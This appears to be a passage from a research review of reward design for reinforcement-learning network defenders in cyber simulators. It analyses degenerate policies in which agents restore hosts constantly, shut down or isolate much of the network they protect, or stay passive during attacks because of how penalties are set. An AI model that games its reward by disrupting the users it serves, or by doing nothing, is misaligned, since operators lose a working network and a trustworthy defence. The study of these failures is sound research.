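The default agents' constant restoring does not quite meet the definition of a degenerate strategy, because it scores badly on the agents' own reward. It looks more like a poor policy that the per-step penalties make easy to learn and hard to unlearn. Once an agent has let the attacker into the enterprise subnet, each Restore there gains it points immediately, and stopping without having learned another defence loses points just as quickly. To improve, the agent would have to act differently much earlier, in the user subnet.

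### Frequent restoring without good timing

Restoring hosts does not protect a network by itself. *Beyond CAGE* reports losses of about 184 and 193 points over 100 steps for Heuristic Restore, a rule-based baseline supplied by the CAGE 2 organisers. Each Restore carries a one-point penalty and a defender can use it at most once per step, so at least 84 points of each loss must have come from the attacker.

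*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) reports a similar result on randomly generated networks of three or four subnets, using an extension of CAGE 2. The attacker disrupted critical services 964 times by the end of the game against a defender that only monitored, and 837 times against the rule-based Restore defender, a reduction of about 13%. The best trained agent limited this to 2. A defender needs to restore the right machine before the attacker moves on from it, and a rule-based defender that cleans up afterwards mostly acts too late.

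### Restoring where Remove would have worked

Claypoole and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in two leading CAGE 2 entries. About 65 to 70% of the agents' Restores were on hosts where Remove would have worked, and each of those Restores incurred a one-point penalty that Remove would have avoided.

Calling this wasteful assumes full knowledge of the network, which the defender does not have. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, worked out from the documentation and source code what the defender can observe. After an exploit, the attacker's privileges on a host depend on the service it exploited. Remove evicts the attacker if that service runs under an ordinary user's account, but fails if it runs with full system privileges, even before the attacker takes the separate step of escalating.

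The defender gets the same alarm in both cases, and in Le and Stadler's model Analyse returns the same result for both. Escalation raises no alarm of its own. Analyse does reveal whether the attacker has escalated, but it takes a step, during which the attacker can escalate.

The defender also cannot see whether a Remove worked, because the observation afterwards records only that the defender tried it. According to the CybORG++ developer guide (copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms under *cyborg_plus_plus*), the original simulator reported every Remove as a success, a bug that Emerson and colleagues fixed.

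The guide also lists which account runs each service. On one of the three enterprise servers and on the operational server, the only service open to attack is a remote login that runs as root, the account with full privileges. Remove can never evict an attacker who came in that way. This may partly explain why the default agents in MiniCAGE, which concentrated on servers, used Remove so little. A penalty on Restore cannot make an agent switch to the gentler Remove on machines where Remove does not work.

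According to the guide, Remove also fails if the attacker escalates on the same step, whereas Restore still works. Le and Stadler instead have the defender act first, which would let some of those Removes succeed. Either way, Restore is safer when the attacker may be about to escalate.

Suppose Remove fails on the remaining 30 to 35% of hosts, so the defender follows it with Analyse, and then with Restore if the attacker is still there. On a server, a failed Remove loses 3 points, 2 for the two steps the attacker stays in place and 1 for the Restore. The expected loss is therefore between 0.9 and 1.05 points, about the same as the single point lost by restoring immediately. This rough calculation leaves out whatever else the attacker does in those two steps, and including it would favour restoring immediately.

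On a user host the same sequence loses at most 0.42 points on average, so trying Remove first is clearly better. How wasteful the entries' Restores were therefore depends on how many were used on user hosts. On servers, avoiding uncertainty roughly justified the penalty for Restore, but the agents could have avoided much of that penalty if the simulator had shown whether Remove had worked.

### The foothold that cannot be restored

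The defender in CAGE 2 also cannot fully remove the attacker. The designers gave the attacker a permanent foothold on a user machine called User0 to prevent trivial defences. According to the developer guide, the defender cannot act on User0 at all. CAGE 2 has no action for isolating a machine either, so the defender cannot disconnect User0.

Every eviction is therefore temporary. In Le and Stadler's model, Restore returns the host to the state it was in after the attacker had scanned it. The attacker keeps what it learned about the host's services and needs only to exploit one of them again and escalate, so a Restore delays it only briefly. If the attacker returns every two steps, a defender that answers each return with a Restore will use about fifty on one machine in a 100-step episode.

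Restore also deletes any decoys on the host. An agent that restores a machine every few steps keeps deleting decoys that carry no penalty and might have slowed the attacker's return, and it must then use another step to replace them.

It is sensible to prevent trivial defences, and intruders do come back in real networks. But a human team that had rebuilt the same server three times would look for the way in and close it. Agents in CAGE 2 can't do that. They can only delay the attacker or evict it repeatedly, so the rule meant to prevent one trivial defence has made constant restoring much easier to learn.

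### A rebuild that takes one step

In both simulators, a Restore takes one step and interrupts nobody. Neither simulator counts the lost working time that TTCP's rules for CAGE 4 penalise.

The MiniCAGE counts give an idea of the size of this omission. Suppose the agents' commands ran on a network where each Restore took a machine offline for five steps, as in CAGE 4, and Restores of the same machine never overlapped. The default agents' 57.36 Restores would then keep the three enterprise servers offline for about 287 of their combined 300 steps, or 96% of the time. The operational server would be down for about 60 steps in 100, while the attacker would have disrupted it 0.03 times.

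The sparse positive agents would do much less damage to the important machines. The operational server would be down for about 2 steps and the enterprise servers for about 5% of the time. However, the four user machines that the defender can restore would be offline for about 79% of the time. The factory would keep running, but hardly anyone in the user subnet could work. Most operators would prefer these agents to ones that take down the servers, but would switch off both kinds.

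In Yawning Titan, restoring on every step was the best possible play, so it makes little sense to blame the agent for doing it. The same is largely true of the sparse positive agents in MiniCAGE, whose reward has no term for Restore. McFadden and colleagues would class this kind of mismatch as a failure of modelling correctness, their term for an environment that does not capture the real security task. They found the problem, wholly or partly, in 23 of the 66 papers they reviewed.

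The default agents in MiniCAGE are more at fault, because better policies existed under the same rules and penalties. But more training would only bring them closer to the best policy for a one-step rebuild. If a Restore occupied the defender for five steps, it could complete no more than 20 in an episode, and it would be unable to respond to anything else during each unnecessary one. Restores take five steps in CAGE 4, where Rice and colleagues counted about 77 and 37 per 500-step episode for the two reference defenders, each a team of five agents. That is far below the MiniCAGE rate, but CAGE 4 differs from CAGE 2 in too many other ways to attribute the drop to the longer rebuild alone.

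## Isolating hosts and blocking traffic until the network stops working

A defender can inflict a denial of service on its own network by disconnecting machines and blocking traffic, which makes the system unavailable to the people who rely on it. A restored host comes back within a few steps, but an isolated host stays unreachable until the defender reconnects it, so a single mistaken isolation can last for the rest of the episode.

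Researchers have warned about this failure more often than they have observed it. Kott (2023) notes in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* that a defence agent's own action could harm a friendly computer, and that designers have to balance this risk against the losses from not acting. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 practitioners, warns that without simulated users, a defender may learn policies that stop attacks but badly disrupt normal traffic. The experiments by Bates and colleagues could not have tested either prediction, because their defenders could not isolate hosts.

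### The argument for shutting everything off

Nyberg and Johnson (2023) make the argument most clearly. Their simulator represents the network as an attack graph, in which each node is a step the attacker can take and each edge links a step to one that can follow it. The defender can switch on defences, each of which blocks the attack steps attached to it. Some attack steps are flags, which the defender has to protect.

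If the reward counts only lost flags, the best possible total is zero. The defender can get it by shutting off all access at the start, which leaves the attacker no moves and requires no information about the attacker. A more selective policy can at best equal that score, and only if it interprets the alerts correctly, which is difficult when some of them are false. The defender in this simulator can switch on only one defence per step, so a fast attacker might still take a flag, but the incentive to shut everything off remains.

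Nyberg and Johnson anticipated this policy but did not observe it. Their trained agents, which lost points for using defences, averaged −50 points per episode, compared with −73 for a rule that switches on a defence whenever a relevant alert appears. This suggests that the agents used defences somewhat selectively, although Nyberg and Johnson do not report how many they used.

Nyberg and Johnson also describe how a defender can shut off the whole network by accident. A PPO policy samples its actions from learned probabilities, so it occasionally takes an unlikely one, and this simulator has no action for switching a defence off again. A policy with a 1% chance per step of switching on a particular defence will do so in about 12% of 13-step episodes, the average length in one of their experiments, and in about 87% of 200-step episodes. Given enough time, the defender can switch on every defence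 even if the attacker does nothing. Nyberg and Johnson suggest always taking the most probable action, or ignoring defences whose probability is below some threshold. Changing the reward would not be enough, because the problem comes from combining random choice with irreversible actions.

### One-off and recurring charges

Whether a penalty deters a shutdown depends on when the defender pays it. In the break-even rule, the benefit of a Restore ends when the attacker returns. If isolation keeps the attacker out for good, it prevents losses on all H steps that remain. With a one-off price c and a loss of l per step from a compromised host, isolating is better than waiting when

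p × l × H > c

Here p is the probability that the attacker holds the host or is about to take it. For example, if the penalty for isolation is 10 points, the loss is 1 point per step and 100 steps remain, isolating the host raises the expected score when p exceeds 0.1. At p = 0.5, the expected gain is 40 points at the start of the episode, 10 points with 40 steps left and zero with 20 steps left. The expected gain is therefore largest at the start, when the defender has the least evidence about which hosts are compromised.

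If the defender instead incurs a penalty d for every step on which the host is disconnected, the total penalty grows along with the benefit. The condition becomes p × l × H > d × H, or p > d / l, however long the episode is. Unlike a one-off penalty, a recurring one also gives the defender a reason to reconnect the host once the danger has passed.

Nyberg and Johnson combine a recurring penalty for defences with a one-off penalty L for each lost flag. A defence is then worthwhile only when p × L > d × H, and becomes less so as the episode gets longer. The table compares the three arrangements using illustrative numbers.

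| Charge for isolation | Loss from an attack | Threshold for p, 20 steps left | 100 steps left | 500 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, once | 1 per step | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 per step | 1 per step | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 per step | 100, once | 10% | 50% | never worthwhile |

A recurring penalty can still be too small. Nyberg and Johnson's flag penalty is 1.5 times the attacker's total working time, and an episode can hardly last longer than that time. Even a defence switched on at the start is therefore worthwhile once the defender is about two-thirds sure that the attacker would otherwise capture the flag. Their episodes also end when the attacker has no moves left, so a defender that could block every route within a few time steps would be penalised for only those steps. This is less of a problem in their graphs, because the attacker can usually continue through undefended attack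 steps for a while.

Yawning Titan imposes a one-off penalty of 10 for isolating a node, the arrangement that most favours early isolation. Acuto, Maskell and D. (2023), in *Defending the unknown*, trained agents on it with a target of 500 steps. Reconnecting a node earned 5 points if it reduced the number of isolated nodes. Because this reward was smaller than the isolation penalty, an agent could not gain points by repeatedly disconnecting and reconnecting the same node.

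The defender could perhaps score well by isolating nodes and leaving them isolated. The smallest network had 18 nodes. The attacker entered through three of them and could spread only along connections, and the defender earned 100 points for surviving to the end. A defender that isolated the three entry nodes would lose 30 points and, if nothing else in the rules prevented it, should secure the win. The trained agents scored between −99 and −130 on that network, so they do not seem to have found this policy, though Acuto and colleagues do not report how often the agents isolated nodes. The penalties may well favour over-isolation, but these results are not evidence that agents learned it.

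### Counting the nodes that users cannot reach

Two earlier studies penalised lost connections directly, and their trained agents acted with restraint. Both used software-defined networking, in which a central program controls the switches and can disconnect any machine with a command.

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, built an emulated network of 32 nodes. The attacker already held three of them and was trying to reach a critical server. On each step the defender could isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. The reward depended partly on how many nodes could still reach the server. The researchers trained two agents with different algorithms, and each isolated four nodes and kept the server safe. One agent left 21 nodes uncompromised and able to reach the server, and the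 other left 20.

About a third of the network was therefore lost, but that includes the three nodes the attacker held from the start and others that became cut off or compromised. The defender could have caused a total shutdown with one action, by isolating the server's own node, but neither agent did so. The conditions were favourable, however, because the detection system found 90% of compromises and raised no false alarms.

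A follow-up, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, used 100 nodes and published the reward for each step t:

r = 1 − α × (U / N) × βᵗ − r_c × C × βᵗ − r_m × (1 if the defender moved the server)

U is the number of nodes that cannot reach the server, N is the total number of nodes and C is the number of newly compromised nodes. The constants r_c and r_m set the penalties for compromises and for moving the server, and α and β are at least 1. If the attacker takes the server, or the defender tries an invalid action, the reward is −1 instead.

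The term in U penalises the defender on every step for every node that remains cut off. With α and β both set to 1 and the other terms ignored, a defender that cuts the server off from all 99 other nodes earns 0.01 per step, while one that keeps 92 nodes connected earns 0.92. Losing the server is worse than either. This ranking is sensible because it leaves a full shutdown available as a last resort without making it attractive. The trained agents' solutions isolated four nodes and preserved 92 in one set-up, and isolated five and preserved 82 in another.

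In the 2018 study, the number of preserved nodes fell to averages of 3.3 and 4.9 when an attacker falsified the states of nodes during training. The reward function was the same as before, so a change in reward did not cause the drop. The averages also include runs in which the attacker took the server, so they do not show how much of the damage came from the defender isolating too many nodes.

### An availability limit that loses the game

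*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) adds a trainable defender to CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator originally intended for training attackers. The defender can reimage a machine, block or allow traffic, and stop or start services. It loses as many points as the attacker gains, but disruption is not penalised until network availability drops below 60%. The defender then loses the game with a penalty of 5,000 points, and the episode ends.

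The penalty is large enough to make breaking the limit by far the worst outcome. Without it, breaking the limit immediately would have been an excellent policy, because the episode would have ended before the attacker could gain much. On an undefended network, a trained attacker gained about 320 points in 2,000 steps.

Kunz and colleagues observed defenders shutting down too much of the network during training. They write that a defender takes a while to learn not to "lock down the network too much", and needs at least 300,000 steps to consistently avoid doing so. A defender that chose valid actions at random broke the limit after about 140 steps on average. This behaviour earns very low rewards and goes away with training, so it isn't a degenerate strategy. It does show that a defender with blocking and reimaging actions can easily disable a small network by trial and error.

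These early shutdowns also distorted the results when Kunz and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together. Each time the defender broke the limit, the episode restarted and the attacker lost its progress. The trained defender held this attacker to 6 points in 2,000 steps because the attacker had never learned to attack. The attacker gained the same 6 points with no defender, whereas a random attacker gained about 61 in 140 steps. When Kunz and colleagues kept the penalty but let the episode continue, the attacker learned to gain about 310 points on an undefended network and 96 against the defender.

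Under this limit, the defender is not penalised for reducing availability from 100% to just above 60%. The reward therefore favours taking down a third of the network if doing so hinders the attacker at all. The published results do not include the availability that the trained defenders maintained, so it is unclear whether they exploited the lack of a penalty.

### Shutdown under noisy alerts

The 2026 MAL simulator study, from the same research group as Nyberg and Johnson's, has the most detailed penalties. It models an office-style network of 37 virtual machines, each rated from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Shutting off a host incurs a penalty equal to its availability rating. Restricting its connections incurs half that, because users can still work within the local subnet. The defender incurs these penalties at every step while the measure lasts, as well as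 penalties at every step for data that the attacker has read or altered.

By the earlier rule, this design should discourage needless shutdowns, but two features weaken that effect. The defender cannot reverse a measure, so it can lose 1,500 points from one false alarm at the start of a 500-step episode if the host has a rating of 3. The attacker keeps whatever it has already gained, so shutting off a host late adds a penalty without removing the earlier loss. The defender therefore has to make irreversible decisions early, on little evidence.

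*The MAL Simulator* compares two trained agents with a rule that responds to every alert immediately and a defender that does nothing. The noisy tests add a 1% chance per step of a false alert for each attack step the defender can observe, and a 1% chance of missing a real one.

| Defender | Mean return, accurate alerts | Mean return, noisy alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to every alert | −6,147 | −61,653 |
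| Trained with accurate alerts | −6,501 | −62,453 |
| Trained with noisy alerts | −9,614 | −60,355 |
| Does nothing | −81,009 | −81,336 |

With accurate alerts, the first two defenders did well by disabling the attacker's entry point almost immediately. With noisy alerts, their penalties rose about tenfold. The smaller training networks had around 260 observable attack steps, so a 1% error rate produced an average of nearly three false alerts per time step. A rule that responds to every alert would switch off most of the network long before the episode ended.

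The trained agents probably did much the same. Shutting off 37 hosts with an average availability rating of 3 for 500 steps would incur a penalty of 55,500 points, close to all three returns. The returns also varied little between noisy episodes, with standard deviations of about 900 to 1,800, compared with nearly 40,000 for the defender that did nothing. They should have varied more if the attacker's success had caused most of the penalty. This is an inference from the penalties. The study does not report how many hosts the agents shut off or the average rating, and episodes could last longer than 500 steps.

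If the inference is right, the behaviour of the agent trained on accurate alerts is easy to explain, since it never encountered a false alarm in training. The behaviour of the agent trained with noise is harder to explain. It did only about 2% better than the rule that responds to everything, but it still scored about a quarter better than doing nothing under the cost function. A near-total shutdown may therefore be a reasonable response to these penalties when alerts are this unreliable and the defender cannot reconnect anything. An operator would probably rather have better alerts or a way to reverse mistakes. The problem could be worse in the network that the simulator imitates, where the estimated false-alert rate was 1.7% without simulated users and 3.3% with them.

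### PPO agents that learned to block more in CAGE 4

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) reports the most direct observation of trained agents choosing more disruptive actions. The paper is mainly about TERLA, a set of extensions that lets one agent defend networks of different sizes. A TERLA agent chooses a general action, such as reimaging the most compromised host, and a fixed rule then selects the host from the alerts. For comparison, Dudman and Bull also trained ordinary PPO agents, which have to learn a separate action for each host.

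Ordinary PPO agents trained on the CAGE 4 reward learned to restore and block less. Dudman and Bull attribute this to the disruption that both actions cause to users, and to the explicit penalty for Restore. A second group of PPO agents trained on a different, "shaped" reward and learned to do the opposite. The shaped reward gives each agent feedback on its own part of the network, using a measure of health:

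health = −Σ (attacker sessions + Σ service unreliability × m)

The outer sum is over hosts, and the inner sum is over the services on each host. Unreliability ranges from 0 for a fully working service to 1 for one that is down. The multiplier m is 2 for hosts that control physical equipment and 1 for the rest. The reward has no explicit penalty for Restore, does not change with the mission phase, and has no term for whether users can reach a service elsewhere.

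Blocking traffic can therefore keep attackers out of a zone and improve the reward, with no penalty for cutting off users. With a penalty of zero in the break-even rule, any suspicion is enough to justify blocking. Restoring also carries little penalty. Dudman and Bull describe the reward as the change in health since the previous step. Under that description, an agent loses points when a Restore takes a service down and regains them when the service returns. With their discount factor of 0.97, the net loss from a five-step outage would be only about 14% of the initial drop.

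They evaluated every agent on the original CAGE 4 reward, over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

| Agents | Training reward | Can block traffic | How they select a host | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | none | no | not applicable | −6,650 |
| PPO with shaped reward | shaped | yes | learned | −6,300 |
| Random actions | none | yes | at random | −5,150 |
| Ordinary PPO | CAGE 4 | yes | learned | −2,825 |
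| Separate TERLA agents | shaped | no | fixed rule | −2,773 |
| Single TERLA agent | shaped | no | fixed rule | −2,048 |

The PPO agents with the shaped reward came close to a degenerate strategy. They did worse than random actions and barely better than no defence, yet most of them appear to have reached a higher shaped reward in training than the separate TERLA agents.

The experiment does not prove that excessive blocking and restoring caused the bad scores. Dudman and Bull chart the actions without giving counts, and do not separate the points lost by blocking users from those lost to the attacker. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* also explains that defenders in CAGE 4 have to block unauthorised connections, so some blocking is correct.

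The effect of the reward is also hard to isolate because the two groups of PPO agents differed in their use of action waiting, which withholds new observations from an agent until its current action has finished. The Restore charge and the term for user access were dropped at the same time as feedback switched from shared to local, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes mattered.

Dudman and Bull suggest that these agents could not target their actions well enough to benefit from the shaped reward, and that the reward probably captured too little of the need to keep services accessible. The TERLA agents' results support the first explanation, because those agents used the same reward and action waiting and did well, acting on only 6% to 7% of steps. But they had no action for blocking traffic, so they could not have over-blocked even if the reward encouraged it. A much better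 test of the second explanation would be to add a term for user access to the shaped reward and retrain the PPO agents with nothing else changed.

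## Doing nothing because acting costs too much

A defender is passive if it does little or nothing while an attacker is active. Doing nothing on a quiet network is usually correct and doesn't count as passivity. If the penalties for acting are high enough, waiting gives the best possible score even during an attack, so even a perfectly trained agent will wait. In other cases acting would score higher, but the agent learns to avoid it early in training because the penalty comes immediately and the benefit only many steps later.

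A passive agent may be waiting because of the penalties, which is a degenerate strategy, or because it stopped trying other actions too early in training. Both behave alike, but the second agent is under-trained and might improve with better exploration. Small models clearly show that penalties can make waiting optimal, but experiments with trained agents mostly show defenders that keep acting.

### The cost at which waiting wins

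In Kreidl's three-state model, waiting through an attack can be the best policy. *Markov Decision Process to Enforce Moving Target Defence Policies* (Zheng and Siami Namin, 2019) adds a fourth state and calculates the costs at which the best action changes. Moving target defence continually changes a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. In the four-state model, the system is running normally, targeted, exploited or breached, and in each state the defender can wait, defend or reset.

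Zheng and Siami Namin raised the penalty for defending from 5% to 100% of the total reward and computed the best action in each state. In their model, the system earns 10 points per step, and defending earns another 5. A defence has a 60% chance of returning an exploited system to normal. A reset loses 4 points.

| Cost of defending | Normal | Targeted | Exploited | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
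| 5% to 27.5% | Defend | Defend | Defend | Reset |
| 30% | Defend | Defend | Reset | Reset |
| 35% to 40% | Wait | Defend | Reset | Reset |
| 95% to 100% | Wait | Wait | Reset | Reset |

The change at 35% happens in the normal state, where there is no attack to respond to, so it is not passivity. If the percentages refer to the 15 points available for a step of defending, 35% is 5.25 points, just more than the bonus for defending, which would explain the change. Passivity appears in the targeted state, where an attacker is already probing the system. Somewhere between 40% and 95%, the best action in that state changes from defending to waiting.

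Once the attacker has exploited the system, waiting is never the best action if the defender can both defend and reset. If it can only defend, waiting is better once defending costs more than 45%, because the defence then costs more than the damage it prevents. If it can only reset, waiting is better once a reset costs more than 65%. A defender with a single high-cost action is therefore much more easily made passive than one that also has a lower-cost action. In CAGE 2, Remove and the decoys carry no penalty, so a high penalty on Restore could stop an agent from restoring but gives it no reason to prefer Sleep to a decoy.

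Zheng and Siami Namin also apply the model to a defence that hides each real host among as many as 10,000 decoys. Defending has a high cost because every decoy needs the same protection as the real host, and so does resetting, because a change to the real host means rebuilding all its copies. In the model, the best action is to wait. They concede that this may be unacceptable in practice and conclude that the technique might not be viable unless its costs fall. That seems right, because if accepting the attack really is the lowest-cost option, the operator needs a better tool, and adjusting the reward would only hide the problem. However, Zheng and Siami Namin assumed the costs and probabilities rather than measuring them, so we can infer little about any real network from the exact turning points.

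Research on preventing side effects from AI systems has the same problem. One approach penalises an agent for how much its action changes the world compared with doing nothing. Inaction therefore has a penalty of zero, and if the penalty for other actions is heavy enough, inaction is the best policy for any task. A disruption penalty works in much the same way, but inaction is less safe in network defence because the attacker continues the attack while the defender waits.

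### The half-point for doing nothing in Yawning Titan

Under Yawning Titan's published reward values, doing nothing earns 0.5 points and a Restore loses 1, so each Restore immediately leaves the defender 1.5 points worse off than doing nothing. The defender loses no points for compromised nodes until the attacker holds more than 30% of the network, so up to that threshold a Restore has no immediate benefit to offset the difference. Scanning for the attacker earns zero, which is also half a point less than doing nothing.

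How much passivity this encourages depends on the attacker's speed. If the attacker can hold six nodes of a 20-node network without penalty and captures one every 20 steps, it will hold only five after 100 steps. A defender that does nothing earns 50 points, while one that restores each node after its capture earns 42.5. Under these terms, the best policy is to do nothing and let the attacker take a quarter of the network.

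Against a faster attacker, the defender should wait only at first. With seven nodes compromised, it loses 7 points per step and earns 0.5 for doing nothing, a net loss of 6.5. If it restores one node and the attacker does not advance, it loses only 1. The defender should therefore let the attacker take six nodes and then undo each further capture. Keeping all 20 nodes clean would also take one Restore per new capture, so tolerating a permanent intrusion saves only the first six Restores, or 9 points in total.

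This calculation covers only the part of the reward that Bates and colleagues reproduced in 2026. Within that part, reducing a node's vulnerability loses 0.5 points but earns four times the reduction, so a reduction of more than 0.25 scores higher than doing nothing. An agent that can make such reductions has a reason to act while they remain available, although they do not remove an attacker who is already inside.

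Other reward settings in the gym could also change the result. *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*, part of the documentation published by the British defence laboratory Dstl, includes separate rewards for losing and for surviving to the last step, both zero by default. A designer can also multiply the final reward by the share of the network that the defender still controls. With a survival bonus of 100 points, an agent that held only 70% of the network at the end would then lose 30 points, much more than the 9 it saves through tolerance. The agent could still put off the clean-up until the last few steps.

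A final reward is also a weak incentive in a long episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, 100 points at step 500 are worth only 0.66 points at the start, less than half the reward an agent gives up with a single Restore. A penalty for losing the network would work better against a fast attacker, because the loss would come sooner.

Doing nothing is off by default in Dstl's *yawning titan.game modes.components.blue agent*, as are restoring, scanning and isolating, so a designer has to choose to include it. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) leaves it out of a version of the gym in which no action carries a penalty, because upgrading a node is then always better than doing nothing. The incentive to wait comes from the combination of penalties in the default list. It has only been calculated, because Bates and colleagues trained their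 agents on a simplified reward instead.

### Giving up before the benefit appears

The same penalties can also discourage an agent from actions that would increase its total reward. Suppose the attacker holds 10 of the 20 nodes and pauses. Doing nothing loses 9.5 points on the next step, while restoring one node loses 10. If the defender keeps restoring, it is level with doing nothing on the second step and ahead from the third, and after four Restores the penalty for compromised nodes disappears. An agent can discover this only by restoring several nodes in a row despite the larger loss on the first step.

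A PPO agent begins by acting almost at random, so most of its early Restores hit the wrong machine or come at the wrong time, and each still incurs the penalty. Until the critic network has learned that a clean machine leads to higher rewards later, restoring looks worse than average, and PPO lowers its probability. The agent then restores less often and has fewer chances to learn when restoring works. If this continues long enough, the agent settles on a policy that avoids the penalty and never finds the better one.

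In 2023, Bates and colleagues tested whether different rewards would make a CAGE 2 defender learn faster or better. Their experiments are relevant to this mechanism, although they were not designed to test for passivity. The team took the winning competition entry, a PPO agent with a fixed rule for choosing decoys, and retrained it on a corrected version of the simulator. For each reward and each of the two active attackers, they trained the agent from scratch 15 times, for 75,000 episodes each. They then tested the trained agents over 1,000 episodes and scored them all with the original reward.

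The first group of experiments changed the size of the penalties, which are normally 0.1, 1 and 10. The second replaced each reward of zero with a positive one, so that the agent earned something for every step without a penalty. The last added curiosity, an extra reward for reaching situations that the agent cannot yet predict well. The table shows mean scores over 100 steps.

| Training reward | Against b-line | Against meander |
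|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Penalties of 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| 0.1 for a step without penalty | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| 1 for a step without penalty | −15.8 | −17.2 |
| Original plus curiosity | −18.1 | −19.0 |

Against b-line, changing the penalties made no statistically significant difference to the final score, though agents with larger penalties learned faster at first. Against meander, two of the changes had a large effect. Dividing every penalty by 10 does not change the best policy, since every total shrinks in the same proportion, yet the agents finished with a loss more than twice as large. That result must therefore come from training. Bates and colleagues suggest that the agent learned slowly against b-line because very small and infrequent penalties gave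 it too weak a signal.

The row with penalties of 0.1, 10 and 100 is harder to interpret, because it multiplies the larger penalties by 10 but leaves the one for a compromised user host unchanged. If the penalty for Restore rose with the others, one Restore would be penalised as much as 100 steps of a compromised user host, and restoring a user host could be worthwhile only by preventing damage elsewhere. Meander attacks every host in a subnet, so it would benefit more than b-line from a defender that had stopped protecting user hosts.

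The scores for shorter episodes fit that explanation but do not prove it. Between steps 50 and 100, the agents in both of the bad rows lost about 0.5 points per step against meander, compared with 0.16 for the original agent. Either leaving five ordinary hosts permanently under the attacker's control or using Restore on every other step would produce a loss of that size. Bates and colleagues did not publish counts of the agents' actions, and without them nobody can tell whether the agents stopped defending or constantly restored hosts.

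Under the positive rewards, which give a bonus of 1 for a clean step, an unnecessary Restore loses the agent 2 points, because it incurs the penalty and misses the bonus. The first compromised user host now loses it 1.1 points per step instead of 0.1. One Restore therefore loses as many points as about two steps of that compromise, down from 10 steps, which should make restoring user hosts more attractive. The scores hardly changed, so either the original agent was already protecting those hosts well, or it was protecting them with actions that carried no penalty.

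Bates and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the bonus did not lead agents to game the reward, for example by not scanning machines that might be compromised. The test is weaker than it sounds because CAGE 2 calculates the reward from the actual state of the network, so an agent gains nothing by failing to notice an intrusion. A simulator that rewarded the absence of alerts would provide a stronger test.

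A curiosity reward should help if agents are passive because they explored too little. In the 2023 experiments by Bates and colleagues, it made scores worse and more variable, and a much stronger curiosity reward did not help in a small trial either. Earlier work had found a benefit, including work by Foley and colleagues on CAGE 2 before the bug fixes. Bates and colleagues suggest that the fixes and the rule for choosing decoys had left little for a curious agent to discover. Their baseline agent was probably not stuck in a passive policy, so the experiment could not show whether curiosity would help an agent that was. Bates and colleagues call the 2023 results inconclusive in their 2026 paper.

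### Defenders that kept acting

Action counts from the 2026 experiments are evidence against passivity. The Yawning Titan agents could not choose to do nothing, but they could scan the network, which carried no penalty and did not remove the attacker. Agents that lost points for restoring and for placing decoys could have scanned at every step, but they did so at most 1.34 times per 100 steps on average, whichever side moved first.

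The agents trained with the sparse negative reward scanned most, about 12 times per episode when the defender moved first. This reward penalises only the loss of every node and never an action, so their idle steps seem more likely to come from too little feedback than from penalties for acting.

Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) provide the most direct counter-evidence in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*. They modified Yawning Titan so that the attacker also learns, and trained both sides with PPO on random networks of 50 nodes. The attacker wins by taking more than 80% of the network, and the defender wins by evicting the attacker or surviving for 500 steps. They trained one defender against an attacker that could see only its own nodes and their neighbours, and another against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw, a worst case they call pessimistic.

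The pessimistic defender stopped searching for a winning strategy and learned to keep its losses small. It used the most heavily penalised action more often, although this kind of training failure might be expected to produce passivity.

| Action | Pessimistic defender | Other defender |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 1.4% |
| Scan | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Reduce vulnerability | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| Make node safe | 38.8% | 41.3% |
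| Restore | 41.9% | 33.4% |

Doing nothing carried no penalty in this game, while each Restore carried a penalty of 6 points. But a win earned 5,000 points, so a Restore was worthwhile if it raised the chance of an imminent win by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. With these rewards, an agent would have reason to stop acting only if it saw no connection between its actions and the outcome. Galinkin and colleagues think the pessimistic defender restored more because its better-informed opponent required a more aggressive response.

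They also multiplied all the action costs in the pessimistic setting by the same factor, from almost zero to very high values. The rewards changed roughly in line with the costs, but the learned policy stayed stable as long as the costs stayed in proportion to one another. This suggests that agents do not become passive as soon as action costs become high.

However, at the top of the described range, the factor would reach a million, and the penalty for a single Restore would far exceed the reward for a win. Under the break-even rule, a defender should then do nothing. If the agents kept acting under such penalties, they had failed to learn the best policy for their reward, and the stability reflects a limit of the training. The sweep therefore does not show that high penalties are harmless, and a stronger algorithm might learn to do nothing where these agents did not.

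The scoring in CAGE 4 discourages inaction. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593 in the audit by Rice and colleagues, and did worse than a team acting at random in Dudman and Bull's tests. A passive team avoids the penalties for restoring and blocking, but loses far more when the attacker disrupts users and services.

### Charging the defender for inaction

Designers can discourage passivity by penalising inaction. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, using Cyberwheel, a simulator in which the defender protects a network with decoy hosts. At each step, the defender can place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The simulator's expert-written reward had no penalty for inaction but deducted 20 points for a decoy, which seems to encourage waiting.

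The researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to rewrite the reward so that the defender would be more proactive. The first version rewarded the defender for placing decoys. The researchers then requested a version in which decoys still carried a penalty. Each action has an immediate reward and, in some cases, a recurring one on later steps.

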